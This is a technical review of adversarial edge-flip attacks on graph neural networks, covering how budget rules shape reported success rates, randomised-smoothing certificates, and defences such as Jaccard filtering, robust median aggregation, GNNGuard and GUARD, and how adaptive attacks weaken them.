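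On Papers100M, the attack succeeded on around 90% of targets with a budget of a quarter of the target's degree. This version is a direct attack, which changes only the target's own edges. Changing a neighbour's edges would alter a different row of the matrix, and the attacker would need another update for each such row.

### Many targets and few attackers

With a single target, an indirect flip is usually a poor use of the budget. It can be worthwhile when the budget is shared across many targets, because one flip can help attack several of them if their receptive fields overlap.

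Suppose 20 targets all link to the same node $u$, and the attacker links a hostile node $w$ to $u$. If $w$ and the targets have degree 4 and $u$ now has degree 22, counting self-loops, then $w$ gets weight $1/(4\cdot22)$, or 0.011, in each prediction. The total over the 20 targets is 0.23, whereas linking $w$ directly to one target would give it a weight of 0.125 in that target's prediction. But the effect on each target is small, so the flip is worthwhile only if several of them were already close to the decision boundary. A new neighbour can also move one target towards a wrong class and another towards its correct one.

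Geisler and colleagues assume no overlap, which suits a small budget on a very large graph. The assumption is harder to defend on Cora, where test nodes make up a large part of the graph.

*Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (2021) analyses a setting in which the attacker controls only some nodes, and links it to a problem from the study of social networks. In the linear threshold model, a person adopts a product once the combined influence of adopters among their friends passes a threshold, and the problem is to choose which few people to recruit first. The recruits correspond to the nodes the attacker changes, and a person's threshold corresponds to a target's margin. In the standard version, with random thresholds, greedy recruitment is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible number of adopters. Where the analogy holds, this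 would give the attacker a fast rule for choosing nodes.

### Where distance matters less

Deeper networks have larger receptive fields, but standard graph networks rarely have many more than two or three layers, because repeated averaging makes the nodes' representations too similar. Diffusion-based models avoid this by spreading information with PageRank weights. A random walk that stops with probability 0.15 at each step takes at least three steps 61% of the time, so edge flips well beyond the two-step limit of a two-layer GCN can alter the prediction, although their influence shrinks with distance.

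This wider reach hasn't made diffusion-based models obviously easier to attack. When Geisler and colleagues changed 10% of the edges of Cora-ML with PR-BCD, accuracy was 64.5% for a GCN, 67.4% for a GCN with PageRank diffusion, and 70.0% for PPRGo. But they chose the changes by attacking the GCN, so the comparison favours the other two models.

Graph transformers drop the limit. Every node can attend to every other, and edges typically enter the model through numbers that describe a node's position, such as its shortest-path distance to other nodes. One added edge can shorten the paths between many distant pairs of nodes. But the target doesn't need its edges to receive information, so adding or removing one might matter less than in a GCN. Mafi and colleagues leave both graph transformers and edge flips to future work.

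When a model classifies whole graphs, for example to predict whether a molecule is toxic, there is no target node from which to measure distance. The model combines the representations of all nodes into one, so flipping any edge can affect the prediction. Attacks on these models are usually evasion attacks, because new graphs arrive after training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes gradient-based evasion attacks that work without access to the model's parameters.

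Locality still limits how much one flip can change. In a two-layer GCN where every node has three neighbours and there are no short loops, deleting an edge changes the representations of 14 nodes. The eight farthest from the edge change only because its endpoints' degrees change. Fourteen nodes are most of a 20-atom molecule but 1.4% of a graph with 1,000 nodes. If the model averages over nodes, an attacker would therefore need a budget that grows with the graph.

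## How success grows with the budget

Success should rise with the budget, but it is hard to tell how fast from the literature because studies define the budget differently. A budget of "5%" in one study can mean hundreds of edge flips spread over a whole graph, while "5" in another can mean more flips than the target node has edges.

### Converting one budget into another

Most studies limit the attacker to a fixed number of edge flips per target, to the target's degree plus two, to a fraction of that degree, or to a fraction of all edges in the graph. The table shows how many flips the first three rules allow for targets of different degrees, rounded down to whole numbers.

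| Neighbours of the target | Five flips | Degree plus two | Half the degree | 5% of the degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 | 5 | 22 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 5 | 102 | 50 | 5 |

Of the budgets that different rules give, five edge flips is the largest for a paper with two neighbours and one of the smallest for a paper with 100. Two studies can therefore rank the same two papers in opposite orders of fragility just because they set the budget by different rules.

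A budget set as a fraction of all edges does not fix how many flips each node receives. On Cora, 5% of the 5,429 edges is 271 flips, or one for every ten nodes. Giving each of the 2,708 nodes five flips at once would take 13,540 flips, about 2.5 times the number of edges in the graph. Studies with a budget per target avoid needing so many flips by restoring the original graph before attacking the next node. They estimate how many nodes an attacker could break one at a time, which is far more than it could break at once.

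The same percentage budget also allows far more flips on a graph with more edges. Five per cent of the edges is 2,217 flips on PubMed and about 58,000 on ogbn-arxiv. A budget of five flips is 0.09% of the edges in Cora and 0.0004% in ogbn-arxiv.

Reported edge counts for the same dataset can differ by a factor of two. *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists 16,316 edges for Cora-ML, about twice as many as in the copy that Zügner and colleagues attacked. The larger figure probably counts each edge in both directions. If so, a 5% budget would be 816 or 408 flips, depending on which count the attacker used.

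### One to five flips per target

Ngo and colleagues give the most systematic curves for small fixed budgets. On the three citation graphs, they found that the average misclassification rate across seven attacks and four undefended models was 27.78% with one edge flip and 52.21% with five. On the two heterophilic Wikipedia networks, the rate rose only from 33.96% to 46.86%.

The shape of the curve is clearer for a single strong attack than for an average over many attacks. The next table shows the percentage of targets that a GCN misclassified after an evasion attack by Nettack.

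| Graph | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 29.6 | 49.6 | 56.8 | 62.1 | 63.7 |
| Citeseer | 28.1 | 45.3 | 49.9 | 58.9 | 59.7 |
| PubMed | 33.7 | 55.7 | 57.5 | 58.7 | 58.7 |

The second flip adds between 17 and 22 percentage points to the success rate, and the fifth adds less than two. Each node has some smallest number of flips that causes it to be misclassified, and the success rate at a budget of $k$ is roughly the share of targets for which that number is $k$ or less. On Cora, about 30% of the targets need one flip and another 20% need two. The fifth flip adds little to the success rate because few targets need exactly five, though it can still have a large effect on an individual node. Most nodes have few neighbours and need few flips, so the success rate rises quickly at first, then slowly once mostly well-connected nodes remain.

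The curve probably flattens where it does because of how the targets were chosen. A fifth of them are the nodes with the highest degree, which mostly withstand the attack, and another fifth are those with the largest margin. An attack that succeeded on every target outside these two groups would have a 60% success rate, and all three rows end close to that. A random sample of Cora's papers would probably give a higher plateau.

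Each flip also lowers a node's confidence by less than the one before, for an unrelated reason. In the simple vote among neighbours used earlier, a target with four agreeing neighbours starts with an average vote of 1. Adding hostile neighbours one at a time lowers the average to 0.67, 0.43, 0.25, 0.11 and 0, because each new vote is averaged over a larger group. A plot of average margin against budget would therefore flatten even if every node had the same breaking number.

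#### Why heterophilic graphs give flatter curves

The average for heterophilic graphs combines attacks that work very well from the first flip with attacks that hardly work. On Squirrel, PR-BCD made a GCN misclassify 69.9% of targets with one flip and 73.1% with five, while Nettack's rates were 1.9% and 2.1%. The average also covers fewer models, because GIN and PNA exceeded the computing limit on Squirrel, and PNA also exceeded it on Chameleon.

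One flip has a surprisingly large effect on Squirrel, where a page has about 80 links. This may be because Ngo and colleagues let tuning choose whether the GCN sums neighbours' messages, averages them or takes their maximum. With a sum or a maximum, a single new neighbour with large values can outweigh many old ones. Results from the naive attack that links targets to hubs support this a little. It reached 72.8% on Squirrel with three flips, though its results with one flip varied greatly between runs.

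An attack's success rate sometimes falls as the budget grows. FGA, the greedy gradient attack, made a GCN misclassify 62.4% of Chameleon targets with one flip but 56.4% with four. An optimal attack's success rate can't fall this way, because it can always use fewer flips than the budget allows. FGA chooses its flips on a surrogate model and uses the whole budget, so later flips can undo the effect of earlier ones on the real model. The standard deviations are 8 to 13 points, so some of the drop may also be noise.

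#### Retraining and running time

Retraining on the changed graph matters most when the budget is small. With one flip, Nettack's average success on the citation graphs rose from 27.76% without retraining (evasion) to 32.48% with it (poisoning). For a GCN on Cora, the gain was about four points with one flip and had disappeared by five flips. GIN still showed a gain on Cora at five flips, misclassifying 65.2% of targets without retraining and 71.9% with it.

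An attack's running time grows with the budget only if the attack picks flips one by one. On PubMed, Nettack took 424 seconds for 50 targets with one flip each and 1,754 seconds with five flips each. PR-BCD optimises all the flips together and took about 173 seconds in both cases.

### Budgets that scale with degree

Geisler and colleagues instead set the budget to a quarter, half or all of the target node's degree. The table shows how often PR-BCD changed a GCN's prediction in their evasion tests.

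| Graph | 25% of degree | 50% of degree | 100% of degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 38% | 65% | 96% |
| Citeseer | 42% | 66% | 85% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 92% | 100% | 100% |

These curves flatten much less because the budget grows with the number of flips a node can withstand. The columns cover different sets of nodes, though, because Geisler and colleagues chose only targets whose budget was at least one flip. The first column therefore covers only nodes with four or more neighbours, while the last includes nodes with a single neighbour.

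The ogbn-arxiv row is far above the other two, and far above what Ngo and colleagues found on the same graph. Their misclassification rates for evasion attacks were:

| Victim | Attack | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | L¹D-RND | 16.0 | 30.7 | 36.0 | 38.0 | 36.7 |
| GCN | PR-BCD | 23.3 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 40.7 | 39.3 |
| GCN | SGA | 36.7 | 48.7 | 56.0 | 57.3 | 58.7 |
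| GraphSAGE | L¹D-RND | 16.7 | 27.3 | 33.3 | 29.3 | 34.7 |
| GraphSAGE | PR-BCD | 20.7 | 24.7 | 22.0 | 24.7 | 28.0 |
| GraphSAGE | SGA | 40.7 | 56.0 | 63.3 | 72.0 | 71.3 |

Each figure comes from 150 attacks, across three runs on a single data split, so differences of a few points mean little. The gap between 92% and 39% for PR-BCD on a GCN is large enough to be meaningful.

The budget rule explains part of the difference in attack success, but only for hubs. An average paper in ogbn-arxiv has about 14 links, so a budget of a quarter of its degree allows three edge flips, fewer than a fixed budget of five. A paper with 200 links gets 50 flips under the first rule and five under the second.

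Differences in how hubs are treated have a large effect on the average success rate because a fifth of the benchmark's targets are the highest-degree nodes. Even if PR-BCD had failed on all of these and on the whole largest-margin group, it could still have reached 60%. SGA came close to that rate, but PR-BCD fell 20 points short, so some other factor must also have lowered its success rate.

The surrogate is one possible explanation for the difference between the studies, since PR-BCD used the victim's own gradients in the first study and those of a separately trained GCN in the benchmark. The weak results against GraphSAGE fit this explanation. But SGA relies on a surrogate in both studies, and it lost to PR-BCD by 34 points in one and beat it by 19 in the other. Ngo and colleagues also describe the difference between their fixed-surrogate and adaptive versions of PR-BCD on the smaller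 graphs as marginal.

The missing explanation may be the search itself. With one edge flip against a GCN, the benchmark's PR-BCD beat SGA by 6 points on Cora and 11 on Citeseer but trailed it by 5 on PubMed and 13 on ogbn-arxiv. PR-BCD does worse relative to SGA on the larger graphs, as one would expect if its random blocks covered a smaller share of the possible edges. Neither study varied one factor at a time, so this is a guess. Still, it suggests that the 39% reflects the attack's setup more than the GCN's robustness.

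### Dividing one budget among many nodes

If edge flips aimed at one node don't affect the predictions for others, an attacker with a global budget can misclassify the most nodes by starting with those that need the fewest flips. Each further success then takes at least as many flips as the one before, so the gain per flip shrinks or stays the same as the budget grows.

Zhu and colleagues based an attack, partial graph attack (PGA), on this idea. To learn which nodes can be misclassified with few edge changes, they ran PGD against a GCN and tested how well five properties predicted which correctly classified nodes became misclassified. Degree and classification margin were the best predictors in most cases, ahead of PageRank, eigenvector centrality and the clustering coefficient (the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are linked to each other).

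PGA then works as follows:

1. Train a surrogate GCN and compute its class scores for every node.
2. Discard the nodes with the narrowest margins, since the model has probably misclassified them already. (The attacker doesn't have their true labels.)
3. Of the rest, keep only nodes with both a low degree and a fairly small margin.
4. For each of these targets, consider new links to nodes in its second most likely class, keeping those with the largest gradients, and deletions of links nearby.
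5. Flip the pairs with the largest gradients, several at a time, until the budget runs out.

Steps 2 and 3 conflict because the nodes with the narrowest margins are both the most likely to be misclassified already and the easiest to attack. Discarding them in step 2 still made the attack stronger. A GCN on Cora kept 66.3% accuracy after the full attack, compared with 68.8% when step 2 was left out.

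Zhu and colleagues also attacked the selected nodes one at a time to see how many flips each really needed:

| Graph | Targets selected | Need one flip | Need two flips | Flips in a 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 276 | 229 | 47 | 264 |
| Citeseer | 245 | 199 | 46 | 228 |
| PubMed | 692 | 511 | 107 | 2,216 |

Breaking all 276 Cora targets separately would take 323 flips, slightly more than the budget. On PubMed, breaking 618 of the targets would take 725 flips, a third of the budget, leaving the other two thirds for harder nodes. That probably explains why PGA's gains slowed on PubMed as the budget rose from 1% to 5%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the slowdown to dense connections, but PubMed has only slightly more links per node than Cora.

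The effect of a given budget depended strongly on which nodes the attack targeted. With a budget of 5% of Cora's edges, attacking fragile nodes lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.0% to 66.3%, while attacking robust nodes lowered it to 75.5%. Choosing targets at random lowered it to 70.0%, almost the same as PR-BCD's 70.3%.

It is less clear that an attacker needs a separate step to select fragile nodes. On PubMed, the greedy attack GR-BCD, which has no such step, brought a GCN to 29.6% accuracy, while PGA, which has one, brought it to 30.0%. PGA did better than GR-BCD by 2.6 points on Cora and 4.6 on Cora-ML. GR-BCD has no list of fragile nodes, but its loss ignores misclassified nodes and favours those with narrow margins. PGA's results also changed little with how strictly it filtered nodes, perhaps because its loss has the same properties and picks out the fragile nodes anyway.

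On very large graphs, even a small percentage of edges is a large number of flips, which matters if an attacker has to pay for fake links. Flipping roughly 2% of edges brought accuracy on Products below 60%. Geisler and colleagues give the size of that graph as 2.47 GB at 20 bytes per stored edge, or about 124 million entries. If the file stores each link in both directions, 2% is about 1.2 million flips, or one for every two products.

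### What success and failure bound

Let $\rho_t$ be the smallest number of flips that changes the prediction for target $t$. If an attack succeeds with four flips, $\rho_t$ is at most 4, but this may also be true when the attack fails, because a different set of four flips might work. Each curve above is therefore a lower bound on the share of nodes whose predictions an attacker could change at each budget.

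Such a limit can be loose. On ogbn-arxiv, someone who had tested only PR-BCD would have concluded that about 60% of the GCN's targets withstood five edge flips, but SGA broke 59% of them with the same budget.

A robustness certificate gives a lower bound on $\rho_t$ by proving that no set of at most $r$ flips changes the prediction, so $\rho_t\ge r+1$. If an attack succeeds with four flips and a certificate covers one, then $\rho_t$ is two, three or four. Attacks also limit how many targets any certificate can cover. On Cora, FGA made the benchmark's GCN misclassify 64.7% of targets with five flips, so no valid method can certify more than 35.3% of those targets at that budget.

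For a few kinds of model, the lower and upper limits on attack success can meet. With local budgets, the algorithm of Bojchevski and Günnemann finds the worst attack on a PageRank-based model exactly, so if that attack fails, no attack within the budgets can succeed. Proving robustness for other models requires a method that treats them as a black box.

### Certifying a prediction with random noise

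Randomised smoothing is one such method. Geisler and colleagues mention a version for graphs called sparse smoothing, which uses separate noise rates for edges that exist and edges that don't. A single rate would not work on a sparse graph, because flipping 1% of all node pairs on Cora would add about 37,000 edges to a graph that has 5,429.

The procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a probability $p_-$ of deleting each existing edge and a much smaller probability $p_+$ of adding each absent one.
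2. Make a noisy copy of the graph, run the model on it and record the class it predicts for the target.
3. Repeat this many times. The class with the most votes is the smoothed model's prediction.
4. From the votes, compute a lower limit $q$ on the probability that a noisy copy gives this class, at a confidence of, say, 99%.
5. Work out how far that probability could fall if an attacker changed $r$ edges before the noise. If the class would keep more than half the votes in the worst case, the prediction is certified for $r$ flips.

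Step 5 requires no knowledge of the model. Suppose the noise deletes each existing edge with probability $p_-=0.4$ and adds each missing edge with probability $p_+=0.001$, and the attacker deletes one edge. That edge is missing from 40% of the noisy copies of the original graph and 99.9% of the noisy copies of the changed graph. The two sets of copies are otherwise the same. In the worst case, all the wrong votes come from copies without the edge, which are $0.999/0.4\approx2.5$ times as common after the attack. The share of wrong votes can therefore grow at most 2.5-fold. If it starts below 20%, it stays below half, and the prediction does not change.

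For $r$ deletions the factor is $2.5^r$, so the condition is

$$(1-q)\left(\frac{1-p_+}{p_-}\right)^{r}<\frac12.$$

An added edge can do much more damage than a removed one. An absent edge appears in 0.1% of the noisy copies of the original graph, but if the attacker adds it, it survives in 60% of the copies. The share of wrong votes can therefore grow 600-fold, so it must start below 0.083% to be sure of staying under half. With several additions, one finds the worst case by assigning the wrong votes first to the copies whose frequency rises most, then checks whether those votes reach half.

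The next table gives the results of this calculation. The last column is the number of noisy copies needed to establish the required share at 99% confidence if the model assigns every copy to the same class.

| Change to certify against | Share of votes needed | Unanimous copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 edge deleted | 80.0% | 21 |
| 2 edges deleted | 92.0% | 56 |
| 3 edges deleted | 96.8% | 142 |
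| 1 edge added | 99.92% | about 5,500 |
| 2 edges added | 99.94% | about 7,900 |
| 3 edges added | 99.9998% | about 2.3 million |

The jump at three additions occurs because the noise almost never adds two or more of the three new edges by itself. At least two of them appear in 65% of the noisy copies of the attacked graph, but in only about three in a million noisy copies of the original graph.

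The required votes are also hard to get, because the noise affects the model too. With these rates, an average Cora paper loses 1.6 of its four neighbours and gains 2.7 random ones, so it ends up with more random neighbours than original ones. Few predictions would stay the same in 99.9% of such copies. Lowering $p_+$ to 0.0001 leaves the neighbourhood mostly intact, but then certifying against one addition takes about 55,000 unanimous copies. The certificate is therefore weakest against additions, which make up nearly all possible flips on a sparse graph.

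Part of this weakness comes from ignoring the model's structure. The worst case assumes a model that reacts only to the edges the attacker changed, even those outside a GCN's receptive field. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed model, which may be less accurate than the original GCN. Certificates are larger when the GCN's predictions change less under noise, and Geisler and colleagues found that replacing the GCN's weighted sum with a softened median can improve them.

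Long computing times limit the use of certificates on large graphs, since the model must run once on each noisy copy of the graph. Geisler and colleagues suspected that even sparse smoothing would be too slow at the scale of their experiments. Ngo and colleagues left certification out of their 2026 benchmark because most of the defences they tested came without code for it.

A global budget of 5% allows 271 flips on Cora, and an attacker may use all of them on one paper, so a certificate for three flips does not protect that paper. Certifying each paper separately would therefore give no guarantee about accuracy under this budget, even though the attacker can't use all 271 flips on every paper. If every paper were certified for two flips and no flip affected more than one paper, each error would require at least three flips, and the attacker could cause at most 90 errors. On a real graph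 one flip can affect several papers, so a useful guarantee has to cover their predictions together.

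## Which edges attacks choose, and defences that discount them

Adding or deleting an edge uses one flip of the attacker's budget, but additions cause most of the damage. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, observed that attacks favour additions, and that the new edges tend to link nodes with different features and labels. Many defences discount edges that fit this pattern. How well they work depends on whether the attacker knows about them and can choose other edges.

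### One insertion against one deletion

In *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) compared edge insertions with deletions. They trained a two-layer GCN, fixed its weights, and tested every possible single-edge flip at every node of Cora and Citeseer. The table shows the percentage of nodes for which at least one flip changed the predicted class.

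| Graph | One insertion | One deletion | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.57 | 14.26 | 79.57 |
| Citeseer | 84.66 | 13.77 | 84.66 |

The first and last columns are equal, so an insertion could also change every node that a deletion could change. One added edge changed the prediction even for a Cora paper of degree 12 whose whole two-step neighbourhood shared its class. These rates are well above the roughly 30% that attacks reached with one flip in the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues. Chen and colleagues had the victim model's weights, counted any change of prediction (including at nodes the model already misclassified), and did not specifically target hubs.

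Part of the gap exists because there are far more edges to insert than to delete. In the connected part of Cora that they used, an average paper has about 2,480 possible insertions and four possible deletions. Even if a typical insertion did no more harm than a typical deletion, the most harmful of the 2,480 insertions would usually do more harm than the most harmful of the four deletions.

Inserting an edge can bring in the features of any node in the graph, while deleting one can only remove features that are already in the average. Suppose a node and its four neighbours each have a score of +1 for the correct class, and the model averages the five scores. Deleting any number of neighbours leaves the average at +1. Adding one neighbour with a score of −6 lowers it to −0.17 and changes the prediction. This difference did not appear in the earlier vote among neighbours because each neighbour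 counted as +1 or −1, so an insertion and a deletion moved the total equally.

Chen and colleagues explain the asymmetry with the *breakdown point*, a measure from robust statistics. It is the smallest share of bad values that can push a summary of the data arbitrarily far from its original value. For the average of $n$ values, one bad addition is enough, so the breakdown point is $1/(n+1)$. Removing values can't have this effect, because the average stays within the range of the values that remain. Real feature values are finite, and Cora's are all 0 or 1, so the argument explains the direction of the asymmetry but not its size.

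Deletion also has a limit, because an attacker who removes all of a target's edges still leaves the model with the target's own features. *GUARD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives this as one of four reasons to defend only against insertions. Two of the others are the findings of Wu and Chen, and the last is that, in practice, customers of an online shop can buy more items but usually can't erase their purchase history. Li, Chen and colleagues expect a model without edges to do only slightly worse than a GCN, whereas Mujkanovic and colleagues describe its accuracy as substantially lower.

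Chanda, Heidari Gheshlaghi and Yahya Soltani (2023) also found, under a shared budget, that adding edges between classes did more harm than removing edges within a class. They tested a GCN, a graph attention network and GraphSAGE. In *Explainability-Based Adversarial Attack on Graphs Through Edge Perturbation*, they picked out important nodes using two explanation methods, which estimate the edges that matter most to each prediction, and then flipped edges among those nodes.

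Data augmentation, which adds or removes edges to improve a model, provides indirect evidence that removing edges tends to do less harm than adding them. *Revisiting Edge Perturbation for Graph Neural Network in Graph Data Augmentation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists nine augmentation methods and eleven attacks. Seven of the augmentation methods only remove edges, sometimes more than half of them, while every attack can both add and remove edges. A model that tolerates losing half its edges at random, or its least useful half, could still be vulnerable to a few well-chosen deletions, but adding the same number of random edges would probably do more harm than removing them.

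Liu and colleagues improve a model by removing edges between classes and adding edges within them, and attack it by doing the reverse. On PubMed, the improvement raised a GCN's accuracy from 79.4% to 79.9%, and the attack lowered it to 76.7%. The attack can also start by cutting *bridges*, edges whose removal splits a connected part of the graph in two, which leaves more nodes with few neighbours. On Citeseer, this extra step lowered the accuracy of DAGNN, a deeper graph network, to 64.1%, compared with 73.8% without it. Some of their tests changed more than 40% of the edges, so these results are weak evidence about small budgets.

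### Why the new neighbours are unlike the target

In a homophilic graph, a harmful neighbour has features that indicate another class, and it rarely resembles the target. In an example Wu and colleagues give from Cora-ML, Nettack attacked a paper with three neighbours by deleting its link to a paper with similar words and adding links to two papers that shared no words with it.

Li and colleagues derive the preference for a one-layer GCN. Let $C_{vc}$ be node $v$'s own score for class $c$, as in Nettack's linear model, and let $Z_{tc}$ be the predicted probability that target $t$ has class $c$. Among nodes not yet linked to $t$, the gradient is largest for the one with the highest value of

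$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_v}}\Big(\sum_c Z_{tc}\,C_{vc} - C_{vy}\Big),$$

where $y$ is the target's correct class and $\tilde d_v$ is the degree of $v$. The bracket is large when $v$ has a low score for the correct class and high scores for its rivals, and the division favours nodes with few links.

This expression depends on the target only through its class and predicted probabilities, so the same few nodes should be good choices for many targets. Li and colleagues checked this by running three gradient attacks on many targets and counting how often each node served as the new neighbour. The 50 most frequently chosen nodes accounted for almost 90% of the choices on Cora and about 80% on PubMed. Most of the frequently chosen nodes had one or two links.

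The pattern can reverse on a heterophilic graph. If there are two classes and every node links only to nodes of the other class, a model can learn to assign each node the class its neighbours don't belong to. An attacker would then add neighbours from the target's own class, which probably resemble it, while the genuine neighbours look suspicious. Real heterophilic graphs are less regular, but attacks also perform differently on them. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, which ranked seven attacks on ordinary models, Nettack was the strongest on homophilic graphs (average rank 1.64) and the second weakest on heterophilic ones (5.48). FGA was stronger on the heterophilic graphs, with an average rank of 1.92 against 3.10 on the homophilic ones.

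### Removing or down-weighting dissimilar links

Wu and colleagues began their defence with an experiment on one paper in a citation graph. After a Nettack attack, a GCN misclassified the paper with a confidence of 0.998. When they let training adjust the weight of each edge in the attacked graph, the new model classified the paper correctly with a confidence of 0.912. Training had given low weights to most of the edges between papers with few words in common.

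They concluded that a simple filter could replace the trained weights. For two nodes with binary features, the Jaccard similarity is the number of features both have, divided by the number at least one has. Two papers with 19 words each, four of them in common, have a similarity of 4/34, or 0.12. The filter deletes every edge with a similarity of zero before training, which takes a single pass over the edges. It barely changed accuracy on clean graphs (80.7% with the filter and 80.9% without it on Cora-ML).

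To test the filter, Wu and colleagues attacked 40 nodes in each of two graphs, Cora-ML and Citeseer, and retrained the model. Without the filter, four attacks left at most 5% of these nodes correctly classified. With it, 60% to 78% were correct on Cora-ML and 78% to 83% on Citeseer. They called the defence attack-independent, but all four attacks choose the same kind of edge and none was designed to get around the filter.

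GNNGuard, a 2020 defence, applies the same idea inside the model. In every layer, it compares the current representations of the two nodes joined by each edge using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. It gives dissimilar neighbours less weight, drops the least similar, and smooths the weights from one layer to the next. Unlike the Jaccard filter, it doesn't need binary features.

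### Replacing the average

Robust aggregation keeps the edges but changes how the model combines the neighbours. Chen and colleagues replaced the GCN's weighted average with the median of each feature, which has a breakdown point of one half. In the example with five scores of +1 and one of −6, the average is −0.17 but the median is still 1. They also tried a trimmed mean, which drops the highest 45% and the lowest 45% of the values before averaging.

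The median has the drawback of ignoring most of the values. Geisler and colleagues proposed the Soft Median, a weighted average in which a neighbour's weight falls with its distance from the median:

$$\sum_u s_u h_u, \qquad s_u = \frac{e^{-\|h_u - m\|/T}}{\sum_w e^{-\|h_w - m\|/T}}.$$

Here $h_u$ is the representation of neighbour $u$, $m$ is the feature-by-feature median, and $T$ is a temperature that sets how quickly the weights fall. In the same example the result is 0.999 with $T=1$ and 0.37 with $T=10$. The result is close to the median when $T$ is low and close to the average when $T$ is high.

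Chen and colleagues tested the median against Nettack with budgets of one to five flips, without retraining. They combined the five accuracies into a score out of 15 that gives more weight to larger budgets. On Cora the GCN scored 2.05 and the median version 4.59, which correspond to weighted average accuracies of 14% and 31%. On the clean graph, the median version had 87.0% accuracy, compared with 86.6% for the GCN. The median helps most at a budget of one, since a single adversarial neighbour is never a majority, and less once the attacker can outnumber a node's few genuine neighbours.

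Robust aggregation also removes the advantage of insertions. With the median, an extreme neighbour counts no more than a mildly hostile one, so the attacker has to change the majority. With five agreeing scores, this takes five edge flips, and four deletions plus one insertion work as well as five insertions.

Li and colleagues compared these defences on 1,000 targets, with a budget equal to each target's degree and no retraining. Their own defence, GUARD, uses the finding that attacks reuse the same nodes. It scores every node by a version of the expression above and deletes any edge between a protected node and one of the highest-scoring nodes (200 on Cora, 500 on PubMed). The table gives the percentage of targets classified correctly after two of the attacks.

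| Defence | Cora, SGA | Cora, FGA | PubMed, SGA | PubMed, FGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GCN) | 13.8 | 11.9 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Jaccard filter | 30.1 | 31.7 | 8.6 | 5.9 |
| Median | 34.9 | 35.1 | 52.3 | 50.2 |
| Soft Median | 35.2 | 36.4 | 51.6 | 54.7 |
| GNNGuard | 59.9 | 54.1 | 66.2 | 58.9 |
| GUARD | 81.7 | 75.5 | 77.6 | 72.7 |

The GCN's accuracy on the clean graphs was 82.7% and 84.2%, so GUARD seems to undo most of the damage. But the attackers chose their edges using an ordinary surrogate model, without knowing about the list. Anyone with the graph and the training labels could compute a similar list and pick from the other 2,285 papers. Those papers are worse choices for the attacker, but the experiment doesn't measure how much worse.

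### Scoring edges by kernel complexity

A more recent defence scores edges without comparing their two ends directly. Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks*, measure how hard the labels are to learn from the graph and its features. They average each node's features with its neighbours', as a GCN layer does, and compute the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ of the results for every pair of nodes. These similarities give a matrix $H$ with entries

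$$H_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}\,(\pi - \arccos s_{ij})}{2\pi},$$

and the complexity of the graph is $2\,y^\top H^{-1} y / N$, where $y$ holds a numerical label for each of the $N$ nodes. The defence can't use the true labels, so it groups the nodes by clustering and uses the clusters instead.

For two nodes with similarity 0.5, the formula gives a complexity of 3 if both labels are 1, and 6 if one is 1 and the other −1. If the similarity rises to 0.9 and the labels still differ, the complexity rises to about 17. An edge between nodes of different classes tends to raise the complexity because it makes their averaged features more alike.

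An edge's score is the absolute change in complexity when that edge is removed. The defence deletes a fixed share of the edges, starting with the highest scores, and then trains any model on the remaining graph. Jia and colleagues report that it outperforms representative robust models under several attacks and can also be combined with those models.

The score is motivated by an upper bound on a model's test error, but the bound doesn't justify the pruning rule. The bound on the error after removing an edge adds the square root of that edge's score, so it is loosest for the edges that the defence deletes. Because the score ignores the direction of the change, a genuine edge that makes learning much easier can also score highly. The case for deleting high-scoring edges therefore rests on the paper's experiments, in which attacks tended to add such edges. An attacker can also compute the scores,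 which depend only on the graph and the features, and could avoid high-scoring edges.

### When the attacker knows the defence

The Jaccard filter is easy to get around because an attacker can choose the most damaging papers from those that share a word with the target. If Cora's 1,433 words were equally common, about 78% of random pairs of average papers would share no words, so the filter would block most of the links an attacker might add. But about 600 papers would still share at least one word with a given target, and the real number is probably higher because some words are much more common than others.

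Mujkanovic and colleagues tested how much this kind of knowledge matters. They sorted 49 published defences into categories and picked one from nearly every category before running any experiments. Their choices included the Jaccard filter, GNNGuard and a Soft Median model. The other four were:

- SVD-GCN, which replaces the adjacency matrix with a simpler, low-rank approximation
- ProGNN, which learns a cleaned graph together with the model's weights
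- RGCN, which represents nodes as probability distributions and gives less weight to uncertain features
- GRAND, which trains on randomly altered copies of the features and rewards consistent predictions

They attacked each defence on Cora-ML and Citeseer with full knowledge of the model and its defence, both before and after training, and with one target or many. They also tuned the defences to resist these attacks without losing accuracy on clean graphs, which favoured the defences. As a baseline, they chose edges by attacking an ordinary GCN and applied the same changes to the defended model, as most earlier papers had done.

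When a filter uses a threshold to delete edges, a gradient attack gets no gradient for the deleted edges because they don't affect the output. Mujkanovic and colleagues switched such filters off while they searched for edges, then switched them back on to measure the damage. For SVD-GCN, they estimated how much of each new edge would survive the approximation and favoured the edges that would survive. They took about half an hour to get a first working attack on the Jaccard filter and three days on SVD-GCN.

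The adaptive attacks lowered measured robustness by 40% on average. For attacks on many nodes, the measure is the area between the model's accuracy curve, plotted against the budget, and the accuracy of a model that ignores edges, so the 40% is a share of that area, not a 40-point fall in accuracy. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN that Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned in the same way. SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML fell below 24% with only 2% of the edges changed. GRAND and the Soft Median model kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their original papers reported.

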